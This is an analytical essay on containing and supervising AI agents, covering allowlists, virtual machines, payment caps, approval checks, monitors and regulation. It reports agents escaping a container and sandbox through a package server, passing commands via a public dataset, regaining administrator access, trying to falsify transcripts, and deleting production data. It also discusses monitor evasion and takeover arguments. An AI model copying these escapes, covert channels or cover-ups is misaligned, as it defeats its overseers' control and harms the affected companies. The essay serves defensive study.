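Most incidents in Bouke's audit involved an open route to the internet. A firewall that blocks every connection except those on an approved list closes that route. Such a firewall would have stopped the Claude models in Irregular's tests from attacking real companies, however they interpreted their surroundings.

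The wholesaler would lose little by using an allowlist, since its agent needs to reach only the mailbox, the purchasing records, the ledger and the bank. An allowlist would hinder an agent that does research or writes software much more, because the agent may need a web page or software package that nobody could have listed in advance. AISI left internet access on in its own tests for that reason.

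OpenAI had chosen a common compromise, an internal server that fetched packages for its agents. OpenAI now says that blocking direct access was not enough when agents could still reach and exploit shared services that had their own outside connections. An approved website can also relay messages if it lets users post material. During the attack, agents passed commands and results through a public dataset on Hugging Face. Anyone drawing up a list of approved destinations therefore has to consider what each one can contact or publish, as well as its purpose.

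### Isolation in virtual machines

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A container is a lighter form of isolation in which programs share the core of the host machine's operating system. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI used a recently published flaw in that core to escape a container and take control of the host. The escape worked because the host still ran the flawed version. A virtual machine would have put another layer between the agents and the host, although virtual machines have flaws too.

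If the agent in the university laboratory had been running in a virtual machine, it could still have installed the unwanted tool. But the staff could have discarded the machine and restored a clean copy, instead of finding the damage piece by piece over several days.

Virtual machines use more computing power than containers, and they separate an agent from the files on its user's computer, which the user often wants it to work on. Many people therefore let an agent act with the full permissions of their own account. @IT reports that NIST warns against this but expects people to keep running agents on their own machines, so it suggests they use strict containers or a hardened environment.

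Isolation does not restrict what an agent does with a credential it already has. An agent that cannot escape its virtual machine could still empty a bank account if someone had put the account's credential inside.

### Caps on payments and deletions

A cap limits the damage an agent can do if it goes wrong. Suppose the wholesaler has $2 million in its account, and its agent uses the accounts staff's bank credential, which can pay any amount to anyone. The company then considers restricting the agent to a list of approved payees, limiting its payments to $20,000 a day, or both.

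| Limits on the agent | Most it can lose on the first day | Most it can lose in five days if nobody notices | Who could receive the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 | Anyone |
| Approved payees | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 | Known suppliers |
| $20,000 a day | $20,000 | $100,000 | Anyone |
| Both | $20,000 | $100,000 | Known suppliers |

The daily limit reduces the largest possible first-day loss by 99%. The payee list does not reduce that loss, but it improves the chance of recovering the money, because a refrigerator parts supplier is easier to find and has a reason to stay on good terms with its customer. Even with both limits, the agent can pay the wrong approved payee or pay the right one twice.

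A daily total also stops the agent from getting around a limit by splitting an invoice in two, because both payments count towards the total. But if the total resets at midnight, the agent can pay $20,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another $20,000 two minutes later, so a rolling 24-hour limit is better. If the wholesaler runs three agents with separate $20,000 limits, it can lose $60,000 in a day. The payee list fails if the agent can edit the supplier file. The limit must be in the bank's system, or in a program the agent can't change, because the agent can ignore a limit written in its instructions.

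On a Friday when $31,000 is due, the agent has to leave $11,000 unpaid until a person deals with it. The wholesaler could avoid this by raising the limit to $50,000, but then it could lose $50,000 in a day. A sensible limit is probably a little above the normal daily total, with a person handling the exceptions.

A cap on deletions has to count the records affected rather than the commands, because a single command can delete a whole database. If the Meta director's email account had allowed an agent to delete only 20 messages a day, she would have lost 20 instead of more than 200. The system can also hide a deleted record immediately but wait, say, 30 days before erasing it, and protect backups with a separate credential, which PocketOS did not do.

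These measures take up storage and make it harder for a company to erase something quickly when it has to, such as a customer's data after a privacy request. They also fail if the agent overwrites a record with false information, because the system doesn't treat that as a deletion.

### An experiment with authorisation rules

All of these controls need a rule for deciding whether to allow an action. In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) compared several such rules in a small experiment on one kind of action, a coding agent's request to write to a file. Zabolotnii built 174 cases, half of them harmless and half with a planted fault, such as writing outside the permitted folders, putting a secret into the code or disabling tests.

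The strictest rule blocked an action if any check failed. A scoring rule gave each warning sign a weight and blocked the action only if the total reached a threshold. The simplest rule checked the file path the agent declared and the format of the change, but not where the path actually led or what the file contained.

In 63 of the cases, the correct decision was to block the action outright. The simplest rule let through 38 of these. The scoring rule, with settings from a software vendor's published example, let through 56, and the strictest rule let through none.

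The scoring rule did badly because no single violation could reach its refusal threshold of 0.6. The weights were 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 or less would fix this without changing the weights. Zabolotnii proves that the scoring rule would then make the same decisions as the strictest rule, provided each warning sign is a simple yes or no.

The strictest rule's perfect result is less impressive than it looks, because Zabolotnii wrote both the checks and the cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then wrote 124 more cases without seeing the checks, 79 of them with faults, and the strictest rule let through 35. Some of those faults were of kinds the checks were never meant to catch, but of the 62 they should have caught, 16 (about 26%) got through. The best-tuned scoring rule missed the same cases, since neither rule can respond to a fault that no check detects.

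In a further test, Zabolotnii compared a fuller design, which also tracked approvals and changes over time, with a conventional system with the same features. Both matched two AI judges on all 72 decisions, so the new design showed no advantage.

The experiment supports only two recommendations: a system should refuse an action for a single serious violation, and it should check what the action does instead of how the agent describes it. The wholesaler's system should therefore compare its payee list with the account number that will receive the money, not the name on the payment. Zabolotnii did not measure how often agents attempt violations in real use, or test payments, networks or virtual machines.

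### When the agent finds a flaw in the boundary

The main objection to relying on access controls is that capable agents can break them, and the July intrusion supports this objection. When OpenAI rebuilt its package server in early July, it restricted the kinds of request that agents could send. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the server were refused on 6 July, but 35 hours later an agent reached the public internet through it. The Astra models' results on AISI's hardened network suggest that agents have since become better at breaking such controls.

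NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA have issued ten new voluntary practices that address this kind of restart. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that developers are advised to confirm containment before letting agents resume work. The three refused requests were weak evidence of containment.

The usual answer to the objection is to use several controls that fail for different reasons. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of getting past each of three controls. If their failures are independent, it gets past all three about once in 8,000 attempts (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). If all three rely on the same server, and the attack has a 5% chance of taking over that server, it gets past all three about once in 20 attempts.

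OpenAI's arrangement in July was closer to the second case. When an agent gained control of the virtual machine around its sandbox on 9 July, the outbound network controls worked as intended as a second layer and blocked its attempt to reach the internet. The agent then got out through the package server, which it was allowed to use and which provided a route past those controls.

But the arithmetic overstates the protection against persistent agents, because they can try repeatedly and, if they share discoveries, need to beat each layer only once. Extra layers therefore delay such agents more reliably than they stop them, and the delay is most useful if somebody is monitoring the agents.

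The controls OpenAI is now adding follow this principle. On 20 July the company required a small virtual machine for each workload and at first denied all outbound access. It later removed the package server from the sandbox system. Under the new design, high-risk workloads have no direct or indirect route to the internet, apart from a cached service for workflows that need one. Separate network controls apply at the sandbox and at the surrounding group of machines, and technical controls are meant to stop a compromised workload from changing its own boundary. OpenAI also plans to have its own models attack these defences regularly.

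These changes closely match the failures in July, so they are plausible, but OpenAI describes only their intended effects and gives no test results. The same company also configures both sets of network controls, so one misunderstanding among its staff could weaken both. Models that search for flaws may miss the same ones as the people who set the tests, much as Zabolotnii's checks missed faults that their author had not thought of.

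An ordinary company can sometimes make a limit more independent of its own computers at little cost, because another organisation already controls part of the system. If the bank enforces the wholesaler's $20,000 limit, an agent that takes over every computer at the wholesaler still faces the limit on the bank's servers. This works only if the wholesaler's computers don't hold the credential for raising the limit.

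## Supervising an agent while it works

An agent can still make mistakes within its access limits, such as paying the wrong approved supplier. Supervising it while it works involves four tasks, and the evidence for each is uneven.

| Task | Who does it | How fast it must happen | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving actions | The user, or an automatic check | Before the action runs | A large experiment by one company, in which people did badly and an automatic check did well |
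| Noticing bad actions | Monitoring software, then a person | Within hours for a long intrusion, within seconds for a deletion | Mostly companies' estimates about their own monitors |
| Stopping the agent | A person on duty, or an automatic cut-off | Before the harm spreads | Incident records, but no trials |
| Undoing the damage | System administrators, sometimes with help from outsiders | Before backups expire or money moves on | Incident records, but no trials |

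### Approving actions beforehand

Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions protects a company only if that person reads the requests. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. The same post from August reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they can be critical when asked about something larger than a single command. But many have stopped answering the smaller questions, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission prompts switched off.

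Anthropic studied this habit in 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not why. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that the check had allowed.

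The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so an engineer with a live database might have been more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who use the automatic check produce about 25% more code changes. The decline during sessions is harder to dismiss, because the testers had no less at stake later in a session.

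In Anthropic's "auto mode", a second AI model examines each potentially harmful action before it runs. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue for a bad decision. The check's first stage is quick and errs towards blocking. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, it wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second stage rechecks only the flagged actions, and reduced that figure to 0.4%.

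Reducing interruptions also increased misses. The full check let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, found a miss rate well above 17% on tasks designed to leave unclear how far the user's permission extended. The two results are compatible because the check is weakest when consent is unclear, as it often is in everyday office instructions.

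Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

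Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. I think the figures support using an automatic check for routine steps and saving people's attention for a few important decisions. The wholesaler's manager could approve one list of payments each Thursday, with any changed bank account marked, instead of answering 40 separate requests. Anthropic does not report whether people who review a plan catch more of its dangerous steps, so my suggestion is only a reasonable guess.

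### Noticing bad actions

The Decoder reports that the intruders at Hugging Face carried out about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days. That is an average of one every 12 seconds. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September that agents often work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

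After the July intrusion, OpenAI estimated how its monitors would have performed. One of them, auto-review, is available to customers of its coding product. It has a second model check any action that needs elevated permissions, then blocks the action or asks the user. In preliminary tests on records of the attack, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Another monitor examines agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and OpenAI has expanded its use since July. OpenAI says this monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

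These are OpenAI's own estimates, made while looking for an attack it had already studied, and it acknowledges that hindsight has improved its ability to find this kind of behaviour. Its report omits the number of runs it tested with auto-review and how often either monitor would have flagged harmless work in the same period. The false-alarm rate matters because a monitor that flagged everything would also have caught the attack.

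Outsiders have also tested these systems. METR's *Updates* page reports that one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found a number of new vulnerabilities, which METR announced on 22 October. METR had reported several in Anthropic's monitoring in March. A determined expert could therefore find gaps in both systems, but the tests do not establish how often an agent would exploit one on its own.

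False alarms are a more ordinary problem, and they get worse when bad actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, of which 100 are bad. Its monitor catches 95% of the bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. That produces 95 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. At five minutes each, one person would need about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks, to review them. By then the reviewer would probably be dismissing alarms as automatically as Anthropic's testers approved commands.

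The next table compares different monitors on the same million actions. The third row uses the rates Anthropic measured for its own check.

| Bad actions caught | Harmless actions wrongly flagged | Total alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 10,094 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 10,099 | 1.0% |
| 83% | 0.4% | About 4,080 | 2% |
| 95% | 0.01% | About 195 | 49% |

Reducing false alarms changes the reviewer's job far more than catching every bad action does. How many false alarms people can tolerate depends on what happens after each one. In Claude Code, a wrongly blocked action usually leads to one retry, because the agent finds another way to do the work, so users can tolerate thousands of them. Nobody could tolerate that many if each one meant a phone call at night.

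False alarms are easier to filter out during a long intrusion. An agent that breaks into a company takes many bad actions, so the monitor can wait for several alarms about the same agent before it calls a person. A deletion as fast as the one at PocketOS may produce only one alarm. A monitor helps against such a fast action only if it works as an approval gate and checks the command before it runs.

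### Stopping the agent

OpenAI's responders let the run continue after the monitoring alert of 27 June. An alert has no effect unless it reaches someone who has both the authority to halt the work and a duty to do so in defined circumstances. Someone with only the authority may hesitate, because they could easily be blamed for wasting an expensive experiment if the stop proved unnecessary, but wouldn't have to justify letting the work continue.

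OpenAI's reasoning monitor is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. The people paged may end the experiment, and OpenAI now expects them to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

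If OpenAI meets both targets, a dangerous run will stop about an hour after the monitor detects it. The July agents took nearly 13 hours to spread across Hugging Face's clusters, so an hour might have been fast enough. On 19 July, under the old arrangements, responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs.

Supervisors also need a reliable way to stop the agent, by ending the program or cancelling its credentials, that does not depend on the model obeying a message. Typed messages did not stop the agent that was deleting the Meta director's email.

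To shut down an agent, a large organisation also has to find every copy of it. OpenAI blocked the hacking evaluation on 20 July, and by 23 July its staff had reported that all work with that family of research models was shut down. On 29 July the company shut down one more version, which it had overlooked because that version was handling little traffic.

Claude Code stops automatically after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total during a session, and hands control to the user. If it is running without a user, it ends the session. This is much safer than the approach in AISI's tests of Astra, where an agent that waited for permission got a stock reply telling it to use its best judgement.

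A small company needs the same arrangement on a smaller scale. The wholesaler should name a person, and a deputy to cover Friday afternoons, who can each cancel the agent's bank credential without asking anyone first.

AI companies also stopped whole categories of work in 2026. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it planned to deploy. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training again got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models.

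These pauses were expensive, which strongly suggests that both companies took the incidents seriously. But they provide little evidence that pausing fixes the cause, since OpenAI's next escape came about three weeks after it restarted its largest run. Each company also decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

### Undoing the damage

A backup is useful only if the agent cannot delete it, as it could at PocketOS, and only if it predates the agent's changes, so whoever restores a system needs to know when those changes began. Restoring OpenAI's package server from a copy made on 1 July would have brought back the administrator accounts that agents had created there on 26 June. OpenAI now says the agents wrote their first file on 20 April.

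Stopping an agent does not remove what it has built. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages and shut down six workloads they had started. OpenAI then began rebuilding the whole cluster, its database and its storage. Rebuilding takes more work than removing each change separately, but agents had already regained control once by using leftover key material.

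Some actions cannot be undone. Anthropic grades harm from 0 to 10, partly by how reversible it is. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A backup can restore deleted rows, but nobody can recall a leaked file. The owner can sometimes make the leaked copy less useful, as Hugging Face did by replacing its stolen credentials, but this doesn't work for a customer's medical records.

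Irreversible actions therefore warrant the strictest controls. Anthropic designed its automatic check never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to run the command personally or leave auto mode. A delay can also give people time to cancel an action before it becomes irreversible. If the wholesaler's bank holds each of the agent's payments for two hours, the manager can cancel a mistaken payment in that time, but urgent payments have to wait as well.

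Recovery depends on records that the agent cannot alter. OpenAI says the July agents tried to falsify their transcripts, but that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The outside investigators were able to trace messages to the agents that wrote them, which supports this. METR argued on 6 October that companies should protect such tools as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

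The wholesaler's agent writes in the ledger but cannot edit the bank's statement, so an employee who compares the two every morning would find a payment the agent had recorded wrongly or left out, probably while the bank still had some chance of recovering the money.

### Supervision from outside

The company that runs an agent usually holds the logs, so it decides how much others learn. On 28 July, METR published a proposal for independent investigations of serious incidents. As The Decoder describes it, investigators would establish what the agents did, which safeguards were active and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff. In the most thorough version, they would remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour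 changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, whereas OpenAI gave its outside investigators six days on site.

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of those investigators, calls focusing only on better test security a "losing battle" because agents will be much more capable in six months. She wants enforced rules that apply to every company.

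So far most outside supervision is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside the company. Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and an open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. I find this convincing because an evaluator with a valuable partnership to protect has a reason to soften bad news.

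Two experts quoted by Common Dreams say that no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate an incident like the July intrusion. They want a federal body that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony. Aviation, healthcare and industrial operations offer a model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that they have formal systems for reporting near misses as well as accidents, so investigators can study patterns across many cases. The message board that OpenAI discovered in May would have been a useful near miss to report.

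US lawmakers have proposed a Kill Switch Act, which would let federal authorities halt AI models, and a bipartisan bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. At the Senate hearing on 30 September, subcommittee chairman Josh Hawley argued that developers should pay for the harm their agents cause, while Painter asked for more public reporting of incidents. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

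The courts may act sooner. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California on 29 September over the intrusion. The group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not seeking damages. OpenAI says the case has no merit.

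Since 1 January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour limit from 1 January 2027. California's definition of a critical safety incident focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so an intrusion that exposes data but injures nobody may fall outside it.

The European Union's AI Act goes further on human oversight. It requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand, override and stop them, and it requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Most of these requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.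 The high-risk category includes credit scoring and safety components in electricity supply, but probably not an agent that pays a wholesaler's invoices. The Act also generally exempts testing before a system goes on the market, so it would probably not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the July attack.

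## Does serious risk require superintelligence?

Some proposed laws target superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every task. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Rep. Greg Casar and Sen. Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban it permanently. Such a ban would not have covered the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, which ran on a commercially available model. That gap matters only if ordinary agents can also do serious harm. The argument that they can has four premises:

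1. Agents hold authority over valuable systems.
2. They sometimes act out of scope.
3. They act faster, and in greater numbers, than people can review.
4. Connected systems spread failures.

If all four hold, an out-of-scope action can do great damage before anybody stops it. The agent must be able to use its tools, but it does not have to be cleverer than the people around it.

The strongest evidence is for agents acting outside the scope of their tasks. They have done so in tests, in training and at work, although nobody knows how common this is in everyday use. Agents' authority varies by sector. Coding agents have held credentials that could delete a company's live systems, and an agent can move money if a customer shares their bank password with it. But no public account describes an agent that controls grid breakers or directs aircraft, so the argument doesn't yet support forecasting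 blackouts or collisions.

An agent's speed leads to a serious loss mainly where no automatic limit exists. Nobody could have reviewed the PocketOS agent's commands in nine seconds, but an automatic cap on deletions would have worked in that time. Connected systems can spread failures, as they did in Microsoft's November outage, which apparently involved no agent. But no public case shows an agent's mistake setting off failures across many companies.

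### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In 2012, software far simpler than an AI agent caused an accident that met all four conditions. Knight Capital, a brokerage, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August its trading system ran out of control for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, later fined it $12 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure step by step. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

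Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. SMARS still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once a customer had all the shares requested. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven servers and missed the eighth, and nobody checked the installation. When the market opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders with that setting reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had its counter.

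The result was 4 million trades in 154 stocks, nearly 19,000 for each customer order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Knight's staff had some chance to prevent this. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent them 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior employees saw the positions growing at the open, but their monitoring tool did not display the limits, lagged in heavy trading and could not stop an order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the trades piled up but had not connected it to any automatic control. Unwanted positions were growing by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit could have stopped the trading almost immediately.

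While the orders continued, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. This activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, prices moved by more than 10% while Knight made up over half the trading. But some investors got better prices as a result, so much of the money Knight lost went to other traders. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

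Knight shows that software needs no intelligence to cause a serious loss if it can spend a firm's money quickly and nothing stops it. People remember it as an extreme case, so it does not show how often such losses happen. Power Peg repeated one error and could not look for a way around a limit, whereas an AI agent might split a payment to stay under a cap. But an agent can also sometimes recognise a mistake and stop, as Google's Gemini apparently did in its tests.

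### Perrow's theory of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a general explanation of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He classified systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and operators may not understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly triggers the next and there is little slack, so a fault spreads before anyone can intervene.

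A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a cancelled lecture can be held the following week. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argued that in such a system, small faults will eventually combine into an accident that nobody foresaw. He called these accidents "normal" because they result from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent. He also warned that safety devices can make matters worse, since each adds parts that may interact unexpectedly.

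Much of this fits Knight. Moving the counter in 2005 and reusing the setting in 2012 were each harmless until they combined, and the engineers made the problem worse by trying to fix it without understanding it. But the SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have averted the event, which suggests that it was not inevitable. Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers, object to Perrow more broadly, because they find that disciplined organisations can run complex, tightly coupled systems for long periods with few accidents.

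AI agents probably make systems both more complex and more tightly coupled. They add complexity because nobody can list their steps in advance. In one unplanned interaction, agents turned OpenAI's package server into a message board and then a route to the internet. Agents tighten coupling when they replace a person who would have paused to look. Delaying an agent's payments would loosen it again.

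### A cascade without rogue agents

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an article on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, applies a similar idea to many agents at once. Its fictional scenario, in which hundreds of people die, begins in July 2028 with a minor bug at a large internet provider. Agents at the affected companies automatically rent servers elsewhere. Agents at the other providers mistake the rush for a cyberattack and lock out new customers. Companies then switch to their own machines, which raises demand for electricity, and agents at the utilities respond with rolling blackouts. Self-driving cars stop in the street and block ambulances, while investors' trading agents chase the swings in share prices.

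Every agent in the story does what its owner wants, so none of them is rogue. Testing each agent separately would miss the danger, which arises from how the agents' reactions combine. The article therefore recommends that AI companies test what happens when different models interact, and that they publish the results.

The scenario's weakness is that every step has to happen. For instance, utilities would have to let agents impose blackouts, although official guidance says language models should not make safety decisions. If each of five steps had an even chance of happening, the full sequence would occur about 3% of the time once it started (0.5^5). That makes this particular scenario less worrying, but connected systems allow many possible sequences, and nobody has estimated the chance that at least one of them will occur.

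### Why copies of one model may fail together

Many companies build their agents on the same few models. Copies of a model have the same training, so they may have the same blind spots.

Suppose 1,000 companies use an agent that has a 1% chance of a serious error each day. If the errors are independent, about 10 companies have one on a typical day, and more than 30 almost never do. Now suppose that all the errors come from a new invoice format that the model misreads, and that it reaches every company at once, one day in 100. The average is still 10 errors a day, but all 1,000 companies have them on the same day. Banks and software suppliers can help 10 customers at once far more easily than 1,000. Having a second copy of the model check the first would not help, because it would misread the invoices too.

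Reality lies somewhere between these cases. If *n* agents each fail with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' failures, the variance of the daily total is

*n* *p* (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

In the example, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance, which measures how far a typical day departs from the average) is about 3 companies when the correlation ρ is zero and about 32 when it is only 0.1. Weak similarities between agents can therefore make very bad days much more likely without changing the average.

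Nobody has published a good estimate of the correlation ρ for deployed agents. About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on one model, but they also exchanged messages on a message board, so their similar behaviour may have come from the messages rather than the model. AISI's tests of Astra suggest ρ is well below 1, because copies facing the ten most provocative scenarios attacked in only about half of the runs. This inconsistency makes agents less reliable, but also less likely to fail simultaneously.

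### How large a loss the argument supports

A rough formula shows what determines the size of an accident:

total loss = organisations affected × loss per minute × minutes before it stops

In each organisation, the agent's authority also limits the damage it can do, because it can't spend money its credentials don't give it access to. Knight lost about $10 million a minute for 45 minutes. At that average rate, an automatic stop after one minute would have limited the loss to about $10 million.

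| Size of loss | What it would take | Nearest case | Support from the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's database, or one service for hours | An agent with more access than its task needs | PocketOS; Kiro at AWS | Strong, because it has happened |
| Hundreds of millions of dollars at one firm | Authority over the firm's money, with no automatic cap | Knight Capital, without AI | Good, for any firm that grants such authority |
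| Billions of dollars across many firms | A shared cause, such as one model or supplier | None known to involve agents | Possible, but with unknown likelihood |
| Over $100 billion, or a million deaths | Lasting control of many systems, or of dangerous equipment | None | Weak without further assumptions |

The threshold in the last row comes from a survey of 272 AI experts on catastrophic risks. Rai reports in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* that the experts gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 12% chance of reaching it within five years, even with practical countermeasures. That category includes deliberate attacks by people using AI, so the figure is not an estimate for rogue agents. Knight's loss was less than 0.5% of $100 billion.

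GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* similarly predicts crises that could cause panic and deaths, but not the end of civilisation.

Estimates for the worst outcomes are much harder to check. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project in which AI systems forecast a chance below 0.5% that AI will kill roughly a billion people by 2030. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects that estimates of extinction risk have no validated method behind them. Harford points out that smaller losses can be observed and may reveal something about larger ones. This is an advantage of the argument from ordinary agents, because insurers and regulators can count the losses these agents cause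 as they occur. But small losses are a good guide to large ones only if they have the same causes, and counting double payments would not establish the risk of a takeover.

### The case for familiar risks

In Breakthrough Journal, two longtime critics of predictions of environmental catastrophe make a strong case that the incidents of 2026 reveal familiar software and security risks. They blame the July attack on flawed training and poor containment, and note that the agents used methods human hackers have used for decades. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. They compare the tests to flights in which engineers push a prototype aircraft to its limits to see what breaks.

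They also call misalignment an incoherent idea, because people use the term both for a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and for one that disobeys an instruction not to hack.

They are right that most of the severe intrusions came from tests and training. But their account leaves out the deletions at AWS and PocketOS, where commercial agents damaged live systems while doing normal work. Those agents may have been mistaken rather than misaligned, but the customers still lost their service or data. The objection about misalignment also has little force against the idea of scope, which does not depend on a single set of human values.

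The paper itself says that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous, as Knight's case illustrates. Calling a risk familiar therefore helps more with choosing remedies than with estimating how large the loss could be.

### Achiam's question about coercive power

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, thinks there may already be a few rogue AIs, by which he apparently means systems that keep running outside anyone's control. He expects many more within a few years and calls it wishful thinking to rely purely on containment or alignment. But he doubts the result will be as catastrophic as people predict. He argues that loss of control is a matter of degree and asks what coercive power such AIs would have. *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI*, published by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, quotes his remarks and replies that agents could coerce people by taking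 over the software behind banks, power grids and air traffic control.

That reply assumes the agents could get access, and it treats disruption as coercion. To coerce a government, an agent would have to keep control of a system while its owners tried to remove it, and credibly threaten harm unless the government gave in. An agent that deletes a database causes damage, but it gains no power if it then has nothing left to threaten.

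Achiam's question is therefore a serious challenge to predictions of a takeover, but it doesn't reduce the risk of accidents like Knight's, which involved no coercion. OpenAI's agents also regained administrator control on 19 July, which is some evidence that agents can hold on to access. They lost it once responders shut down the work and rebuilt the systems. Doing the same at a hospital or power station would cause much more disruption.

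### Whether unreliability limits the damage

Agents still make many mistakes, and a long attack requires many steps to go right. If an agent has a 99% chance of completing each step and cannot recover from a failure, it has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. Mistakes also attract attention. The agents that took over OpenAI's package server were discovered because they caused an outage.

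Unreliability limits deliberate campaigns, but it also causes accidents. A more reliable version of Power Peg would have stopped once it had filled the orders.

Having many agents also weakens the limit. If each of 700 agents has an independent 1% chance of finding the next step, the chance that at least one finds it and can tell the others is about 99.9%. Agents are also becoming more reliable at hacking, although their reliability at ordinary office work has improved much more slowly.

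### The case that much greater danger is close

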